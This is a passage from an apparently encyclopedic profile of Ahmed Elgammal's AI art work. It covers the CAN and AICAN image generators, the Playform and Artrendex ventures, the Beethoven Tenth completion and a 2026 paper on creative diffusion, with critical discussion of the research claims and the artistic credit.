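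Marian Mazzone, a historian of contemporary art who chaired her department at the College of Charleston in South Carolina, joined Elgammal for this work. For *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018), Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues trained several neural networks on 76,921 WikiArt paintings in 20 styles. The best network classified 64% of the test paintings correctly. Merging some similar styles made the task easier, and many of WikiArt's labels were wrong.

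A network of this kind turns a painting into a long list of numbers before it classifies its style. The researchers added two narrower layers near the end, which made the numbers for similar paintings more alike. They then looked for the directions in which the resulting 512 numbers varied most. Fewer than ten directions accounted for 95% of the variation among 1,485 well-known Western paintings, and the first two accounted for 60% to 74%.

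When the researchers plotted the paintings along the first two directions, the paintings from one network formed a rough circle in historical order, from the Renaissance through Baroque, Impressionism and Cubism to abstract and Pop Art. Across the networks, position around the circle had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 with date, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nobody had given the networks any dates, and the labels divided the paintings roughly by period without indicating the order of the periods. The networks recovered much of that order because styles close in time tend to look alike.

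Elgammal and colleagues also compared the directions with the ideas of Heinrich Wölfflin (1864–1945), a Swiss art historian who described the change from Renaissance to Baroque through five pairs of opposites. One pair contrasts scenes arranged in flat layers with scenes that recede into depth. Another contrasts clear outlines with "painterly" forms that merge. Art historians rated 1,000 of the paintings on each pair. The first direction matched the ratings for depth most closely, and the second matched those for outline.

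The highest of these correlations was 0.53, which accounts for only 28% of the variation in the ratings, so the researchers' conclusion that scientific methods could verify Wölfflin's theories is too strong. They also found a limit to his scheme, because the direction that separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism had almost no correlation with any of the five pairs.

### From a GAN to a CAN

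By April 2017 Elgammal was presenting this research as one programme. The announcement of a Rutgers talk, RuCCS's *The Shape of Art History In the Eyes of the Machine* (2017), lists the work on style and creativity together with "computational models that simulate the art-producing system". That June, *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described such a model, the Creative Adversarial Network, a program that makes new pictures. Bingchen Liu, who finished his bachelor's degree at Rutgers that May, helped to design and train it. Mazzone and Mohamed Elhoseiny, who was by then at Facebook, were co-authors.

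The program is a variant of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z). The discriminator takes an image x and gives the probability D(x) that it is a real one from the training set. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase

average of ln D(x) over real images + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

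and adjusts the generator to reduce it. The first average is high when the discriminator accepts real images, and the second when it rejects generated ones. The generator never receives the real images. It improves because the discriminator's output shows which changes to its pictures would make them pass more often. If the generator succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of 0.5.

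A GAN trained on paintings is therefore rewarded for imitating existing ones. Elgammal and his colleagues wanted something other than imitation, and they followed the psychologist Colin Martindale. He argued that people tire of art they have seen often, so artists must keep making their work more stimulating, but that too large an increase puts viewers off.

To put this into practice, they gave the discriminator a second task. It also learned to sort 75,753 WikiArt paintings into 25 styles. The generator still gained when the discriminator accepted a picture as art, but it now paid a penalty when the picture clearly belonged to one style. For K styles with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the basic penalty is

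−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / K

With two styles, a picture that the discriminator rates 50% Baroque and 50% Cubist has a penalty of 0.69, the lowest possible. One rated 99% Baroque and 1% Cubist has a penalty of 2.31. The penalty has no upper limit, so it strongly discourages pictures in an obvious style. The published formula also includes the probability that a picture is not in each style. With two styles, this doubles both penalties, but the even split still has the lowest.

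The two rewards together favour pictures that resemble paintings in general but no particular style. This is a narrow form of originality. Surrealism, for example, was not among the 25 styles, so the program could not penalise a picture for being Surrealist.

Most of the results look abstract, with no recognisable figures. To check whether the program had simply failed to learn to paint people and places, Elgammal and colleagues trained a version that learned the styles but had no penalty for matching them. This version produced hazy portraits, landscapes and religious scenes, so the penalty probably steered the full program towards abstraction.

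### Could viewers tell the difference?

The researchers then showed people pictures by CAN, by an ordinary GAN and by human artists, and asked whether an artist or a computer had made each one. The human works were 25 paintings by Abstract Expressionists and 25 works shown at the Art Basel fair in 2016. The table shows how often people answered that an artist had made the picture.

| Pictures | First test | Second test |
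|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 75% |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% |

According to the paper's summary, people "could not distinguish" CAN's pictures from work by contemporary artists at top art fairs. This is fair for the Art Basel set. In the first test, people were wrong about 53% of the CAN pictures and 59% of the Art Basel works, both worse than chance. But they attributed the Abstract Expressionist paintings to artists far more often than they did CAN's pictures.

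The choice of human works also made the task harder. Elgammal and colleagues left out Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, because these features would have revealed that a person made them. The result therefore applies only to works that lack two of the best clues and are seen as small images on a screen. Six of the 25 Art Basel works were also not very contemporary, dating from 1956 to 1989.

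The first test had 18 participants, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Together they gave ten answers for each of 275 pictures, or about 150 answers per person. The test used a reasonable sample of pictures but very few viewers.

The first test was also unfair to the ordinary GAN. Its pictures were 64 pixels wide and CAN's were 256, and the researchers enlarged both to 512, so the GAN's would have looked much blurrier. In the second test they used a GAN with the same resolution as CAN, and CAN's lead fell from 18 percentage points to 10.

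The CAN pictures were the same in both tests, but the share credited to an artist rose from 53% in the first to 75% in the second. In the second test, people first rated each picture for qualities such as novelty and complexity, which the researchers had expected to make their answers more considered. If it did, thinking more made people worse at spotting CAN's work. Either way, the percentages depend heavily on how the question is asked.

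In a third experiment, 21 people rated how intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring the pictures seemed. CAN's pictures scored higher than both human sets on all four, which surprised the researchers. The CAN pictures averaged 3.3 out of 5 for intention, against 2.8 for the Abstract Expressionist set and 2.5 for the Art Basel set. The researchers left open whether the differences were statistically significant, and whether people simply preferred pictures that looked more like older art.

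A fourth experiment tested the style penalty itself, which the first three did not do because the ordinary GAN had not learned about styles. Art history students saw pairs of pictures, one by CAN and one by a version of CAN without the penalty. They chose CAN's picture as more novel 59% of the time and as more attractive 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

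## Companies, the Beethoven project and present roles

Elgammal had begun looking for customers for the laboratory's work nine months before the CAN paper appeared. In September and October 2016 he led an NSF grant titled "I-Corps: Artificial Intelligence for Analysis Of Visual Art", according to Rutgers University. I-Corps (Innovation Corps) teaches academics to find out whether their research has a market, mainly by having them interview possible customers.

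### Artrendex

Sources disagree about when Elgammal's company, Artrendex, began. Khosla Ventures' *Artrendex*, a listing by the venture capital firm that backs it, gives 2019, while other accounts give 2016. The later date can't be right, because Bogost (2019) reported in *The AI-Art Gold Rush Is Here*, published in The Atlantic in March 2019, that Khosla had put $2.4 million into the company the year before. The 2016 date fits the I-Corps grant. The 2019 date may belong to Playform, the only product that Khosla's listing describes.

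Artrendex first sold software to collectors and museums. One program helped authenticate artworks, and another suggested works to collectors based on what they already owned. A third product, ArtPI, searched collections by visual similarity. The Barnes Foundation, an art museum in Philadelphia, licensed Artrendex's system for cataloguing images by their visual properties and used it on its website.

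An ordinary catalogue search matches words, so it finds a picture of a stove only if the picture's description includes the word "stove". A visual search turns each picture into a list of numbers, much as the laboratory's style networks did, and returns the pictures whose lists are closest. The museum therefore doesn't have to describe everything first. But a visitor may learn nothing from a likeness, as with the stoves in the Bazille and Rockwell paintings.

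The company also hoped to forecast taste. Jessica Davidson, an art consultant who worked with Elgammal, told Bogost that the system had analysed hundreds of thousands of Instagram posts to predict which pieces at fairs such as Art Basel might be the next success. Elgammal thought AICAN, the art-making program developed from CAN, could help predict trends, and pointed out that the laboratory's networks had put past styles in chronological order. That is weak support, because those networks were trained on examples of every style, and predicting one that nobody has painted yet is much harder.

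### Training a generator on 30 pictures

Playform lets artists train an image generator, a GAN, on their own work without writing code. CAN needed tens of thousands of paintings, but Playform accepts as few as 30 pictures. With so few, the discriminator can memorise the real pictures and reject everything else. Its output then no longer indicates how to improve the generator, and training breaks down.

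Bingchen Liu, Yizhe Zhu, Kunpeng Song and Elgammal worked on this problem in "Towards Faster and Stabilized GAN Training for High-fidelity Few-shot Image Synthesis", a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2021. Rutgers University lists the paper as a collaboration with Playform. The discriminator, which judges whether an image is real, also had to compress each real image into a summary from which a small second network could rebuild it. It could not do this by memorising a few telltale details, so it had to learn about layout and texture.

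They also added shortcuts to the generator so that the early layers, which set the overall composition, could directly adjust the later layers that add detail. The model took only a few hours on a single graphics card to learn to make images 1,024 pixels wide, and it worked even with fewer than 100 training images.

By mid-2021 Playform charged artists $5 an hour or a monthly subscription and let them keep full rights to the results, according to Blake's *This Startup Aims to Use AI and Blockchain Technology to Empower Artists*. The Italian artist Mattia Cuttini trained Playform on dozens of abstract images from his 12 years of experiments with rubber stamps and Xerox machines. He sold one of the results for more than $5,000 on SuperRare, an online market for digital art.

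The company said that about 15,000 artists had used Playform. About 35 had joined a residency programme in which the company helped market their work and took a percentage of sales. Jennifer Chang, previously its head of marketing, was then taking over from Elgammal as chief executive, while he stayed on as chief technology officer. The company had ten full-time employees.

### AICAN in a Chelsea gallery

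Elgammal at first exhibited AICAN's pictures and chose which artists could work with it, rather than offering it to the public as he did Playform. Rock Paper Scissors' *Portrait of an Algorithm*, a press release from early 2019, lists earlier showings in Los Angeles, Frankfurt, San Francisco and New York. At the SCOPE fair in Miami Beach in late 2018, pictures that the artists Tim Bengel and Devin Gharakhanian made with AICAN hung beside others that the release credits to AICAN alone.

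A solo show, "Faceless Portraits Transcending Time", followed in February and March 2019 at HG Contemporary, a gallery in Chelsea, New York. The prints cost between $6,000 and $18,000. The gallery's owner, Philippe Hoerle-Guggenheim, told Bogost that a "large amount" had sold and that he expected to sell the rest, but gave no total.

Buyers had recently become interested in such work. In October 2018 Christie's had sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a print made with a GAN by the French collective Obvious, for $432,500. Obvious had downloaded the algorithm and the training images. "That's not art, that's just repainting," Elgammal said of pictures from ordinary GANs.

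Publicity for Elgammal's own show gave much of the credit to the program AICAN. The gallery's announcement, Meer's *Faceless Portraits Transcending Time*, listed the exhibitors as "AICAN + Ahmed Elgammal", and the press release called AICAN an "autonomous AI artist". Playform's *Featured Stories* also lists AICAN as one of two Playform artists in a virtual exhibition by the World Intellectual Property Organization.

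But Elgammal had made many of the artistic decisions himself. He supplied the training images, which included pictures of skulls and 3,000 portraits from at least two centuries, and he chose which of AICAN's pictures to exhibit. For the abstract series he looked for pictures that had lost their facial features but still resembled familiar figures, and he gave them titles such as "portrait of a king". Hoerle-Guggenheim insisted on elaborate frames for some of them.

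Casey Reas, a digital artist who co-designed the programming platform Processing, objected to the shared credit. He told Bogost that artists should take responsibility for their work instead of handing it to a tool or system they had made. Bogost noted that painters don't list pigment as a partner. He also suspected a commercial motive, since Elgammal's company stood to gain if people thought of AICAN as creative.

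Elgammal answered that "tool" was an unfair word for something that could surprise its maker. He said a camera was a tool because it was not creative. This is not a strong argument for crediting AICAN as an artist. Dice surprise people too, and a composer who uses them to choose notes doesn't name them as co-author. The argument would be stronger if AICAN could judge its own surprising results and discard the bad ones, but Elgammal did that for the Chelsea show.

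John Sharp, an art historian at Parsons School of Design, objected that Renaissance portraits are full of symbols whose meaning a network can't learn from visual patterns alone. One of the training pictures, by Giovanni Antonio Boltraffio, shows a young man holding an arrow that serves as both a weapon and a quill. Together with the laurels in his hair, it refers to Apollo, the god of poetry and archery. AICAN could learn the arrow's shape but not what it refers to. Sharp thought the show was more a technical demonstration than a deliberate body of work.

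### Completing Beethoven's sketches

Elgammal's next well-known project gave human contributors much larger roles. In early 2019 Matthias Röder, director of the Karajan Institute, a Salzburg organization that promotes music technology, asked him to help complete Beethoven's Tenth Symphony for the composer's 250th birthday in 2020. According to *Beethoven X* (Gotham, Song and colleagues, 2022), the work was commissioned by Deutsche Telekom, which is based in Bonn, Beethoven's birthplace.

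Beethoven left very little material. *Roll Over, Beethoven*, a 2021 news item, reports around 200 surviving fragments, while Schalle counts forty sketches in *Beethoven X*, the page for his documentary about the project. The two figures may be compatible, since one sketch can contain several fragments. In 1988 the musicologist Barry Cooper used 250 bars from the sketches to create a version of the first movement.

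Elgammal described the new attempt in *How Artificial Intelligence Completed Beethoven's Unfinished Tenth Symphony*, published in Smithsonian magazine in 2021. Mark Gotham, a specialist in computational music, led the transcription of the sketches and prepared Beethoven's complete works as training data. Gotham, Röder, the composer Walter Werzowa and the Harvard musicologist Robert Levin then used Beethoven's finished symphonies to work out where each fragment belonged. They had to decide, for instance, whether a line was the start of a scherzo, a very lively section usually found in the third movement, or the theme of a fugue, in which several parts echo one melody.

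Elgammal led the AI team at Playform, which had to turn these fragments into longer passages. Rutgers University says that the team used "emerging LLMs", or large language models. A model of this type can continue music much as it continues text, if the notes are written as a sequence of symbols. It estimates the probability of a whole sequence n₁ to nₖ as

P(n₁) × P(n₂ | n₁) × … × P(nₖ | n₁, …, nₖ₋₁)

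where each factor is the probability of the next symbol given all the earlier ones. To extend a phrase, the program picks a likely next symbol, adds it and repeats. This can make the next bar plausible without giving the music any direction over several minutes. According to Elgammal, most AI systems of the time could continue a piece for only a few seconds.

His team therefore divided composition into separate tasks. The program had to develop a short motif into a longer passage, as Beethoven did with the four notes that open the Fifth Symphony, and to follow the conventions of forms such as the scherzo and the fugue. It also had to harmonize a melody, write a bridge between two sections and compose a coda to end a section. The last task was orchestration, the choice of instruments for each part.

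Werzowa's task was to combine the generated music with what Beethoven had written. According to Presto Classical's description of the recording *Beethoven X*, people remained responsible for the final score. A listener therefore hears the choices of several musicians as well as the program's output.

In November 2019 the team tested some early results at the Beethoven House museum in Bonn. A pianist played passages that began with Beethoven's sketches and continued with generated music. An audience of journalists, music scholars and Beethoven experts tried to hear where the sketches ended, but Elgammal reported that they couldn't. When a string quartet played one of the scores a few days later, only people who knew the sketches intimately could tell.

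The test result was encouraging for a first attempt, but the music lasted only a couple of minutes, and Elgammal gave no figures for how people answered. The test also couldn't show that the music was good, because Beethoven's fragments were rough notes, and music that blends in with them may still fall far short of his finished work.

The rest took much longer than the team had planned. Werzowa said in a YourClassical interview (2021) that they had perhaps been "a little bit complacent" in hoping to do in half a year what would have taken Beethoven many years. They eventually completed two movements of more than 20 minutes each. BBC Science Focus' *How an AI finished Beethoven's last symphony* called the result "a complete symphony", though symphonies of the period often had four movements. The Beethoven Orchestra Bonn gave the premiere on 9 October 2021 before about 750 guests, according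 to Deutsche Telekom's *Beethoven X* (2021).

Several critics disliked it. Lebrecht (2022), in *The thin, grim line between music and necrophilia*, called the opening a "student-essay paraphrase of the fifth symphony" and thought the rest was worse. La Folia's *Mostly Symphonies 41. / (Dis)Arrangements 14* called it arrogant to go straight for Beethoven's Tenth, and suggested that comparing the program's output with finished works of the period might have shown it to be subpar. The Beethoven biographer Jan Swafford was also hostile, and admitted in his review that he had known "pretty much" what he would think when the magazine asked him to write it.

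Lebrecht's complaint about the opening reflects a problem with the method. A model trained on Beethoven's existing work to predict what he would probably write next scores well by staying close to that work. Beethoven's own Tenth might have departed from the first nine in ways that any such model would rate as unlikely.

### From autonomous artist to text prompts

Elgammal's view of the artist's role changed several times between 2017 and 2021. In 2017 he and his co-authors wanted CAN to generate art without involving a human artist in the creative process. By early 2019 he had told Bogost, "I'm more into collaboration now", and in an interview with Blanch published that year he called the machine a partner. In his 2021 article on the Beethoven project he described AI in the arts "not as a replacement, but as a tool", although he had earlier said that the word "tool" was unfair to AICAN.

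In 2023 he criticized the most popular way of making pictures with AI, typing a description, in The Conversation article *The folly of making art with text-to-image generative AI*. He argued that artists who used AI before text prompts usually trained models on their own images and so could put something of themselves into the results, whereas text-to-image models learn from other people's images on the internet. He compared this with an 1861 French court case about copyright in photographs, which depended on whether a photograph could express its maker's identity.

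Elgammal accepted that such tools could be useful for work presentations and social media posts, but could not see how they would reflect an artist's true intentions. The comparison with photography doesn't fully support him. Photographers can express themselves by choosing what to include and which pictures to keep, even though they don't make the scene itself. People who write prompts make similar choices, although they control fewer of the details. Elgammal also had a commercial interest in the question, since Playform sold the method he preferred.

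In a talk at OpenAI's forum that October, he asked what artists had gained and lost as language models became part of image generation. He said the gain was that AI pictures had left the "uncanny valley", where images are unsettling because they are almost realistic, and had become useful. That strangeness had been part of the appeal of AICAN's faceless portraits.

### Making improbable pictures

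Elgammal has since tried to make text-to-image models more inventive. In *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, Song and Elgammal (2026) argue that these models have a "counter-creative bias". Training and the standard quality scores both reward a model for matching existing images, so its typical outputs are "intrinsically boring". The paper proposes searching for images that the model is unlikely to produce.

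They used Kandinsky 2.1, an image generator that works in two stages. The first turns a text prompt into a list of 768 numbers describing an image, and the second draws the image. For a prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle", Song and Elgammal ran the first stage 5,000 times, reduced each list to the 50 combinations of numbers that varied most, and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the results. If e₁ to e₅₀ are an image's distances from the average in these 50 directions, and σ₁ to σ₅₀ are the usual spreads, then its surprise, −log P as in the work on abnormal images, is

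½ × [(e₁/σ₁)² + (e₂/σ₂)² + … + (e₅₀/σ₅₀)²] + a constant

A vehicle that is three standard deviations from the average in one direction, and average in the others, scores 4.5 more than a completely average one. The program adjusts the first stage of the generator to raise this score. Song and Elgammal also tried kernel density estimation, the method from Elgammal's doctoral work, but it was reliable only with far fewer than 50 dimensions.

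Surprise has no upper limit, and a picture of random noise would be very surprising, so the program uses two checks to stay on the subject. The first measures how well the image still matches the original prompt and pulls it back if it strays too far. The second uses a separate AI model every 25 steps to test whether the picture still shows a vehicle, and stops the run if it doesn't. Both checks were necessary. Without the second, a search for creative fruit produced a human figure decorated with small fruit motifs, which still passed the first check.

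When Song and Elgammal switched off both checks for pictures of aliens, people rated the pictures as more creative at first, but the ratings fell to zero as the pictures stopped looking like aliens. This agrees with the theory behind CAN, that people like novelty up to a point.

They also compared the method with ConceptLab, which looks for new designs by ruling out known ones, such as a pet that is neither a cat nor a dog. For each of eight subjects, people saw three images from each method and chose the more creative set. Most preferred the new method for every subject, including 70.8% for aliens and 75% for vehicles. The new method was also faster, producing interesting pictures in under two minutes. The test did not include pictures by human designers or ones made with carefully written prompts, so it shows only that the method improves on one earlier program.

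The handbag experiments show why an improbable picture isn't necessarily creative. The program first made its handbags less probable by changing the background, and then by adopting an unattractive style. Song and Elgammal had to mark each result as a region to avoid before the program found new shapes and colour patterns that they liked. (The published formula for this step appears to have the wrong sign, because with a positive weight it would pull pictures towards the unwanted region.) As with AICAN's portraits, a person still had to decide which unexpected results to keep.

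### Posts and publications in 2025 and 2026

Elgammal is still a professor at Rutgers University and director of the laboratory. He also sits on the executive council of the university's Center for Cognitive Science. As of August 2026, his university biography does not mention a company post. The undated profile *Dr. Ahmed Elgammal* calls him "Founder & Head of AI at Artrendex", but that title may be out of date.

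The company appears to be small. Khosla Ventures lists Artrendex as being at the seed stage, the earliest stage of venture funding, with at most ten employees and no open jobs. In May 2026 Playform's website still advertised a programme that offered artists hours of AI training and help with selling their work. It is unclear how many artists still use it.

He has also recently returned to research on authenticating art, one of Artrendex's early services. In 2018 he and two co-authors published a method for attributing drawings by their individual strokes, using Picasso and Matisse as examples. A 2025 workshop paper by Shahrzad Ziaee, Elgammal and Marian Mazzone focuses on hatching, the closely spaced parallel lines that artists use for shading. Hatching is a promising clue because a forger who copies a composition may still struggle to reproduce another person's habits in hundreds of small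 strokes.

Another 2025 paper, written with Toufiq Parag, is about efficiently processing long inputs of text or other data. The university lists two chapters for 2026 in a forthcoming Routledge book on AI in the creative industries. Elgammal wrote one alone, on the "creative trade-offs" of a decade of AI art. The other, written with Röder, Werzowa and Gotham, is an account of the Beethoven project, described in its title as a "Human–Machine Collaboration".
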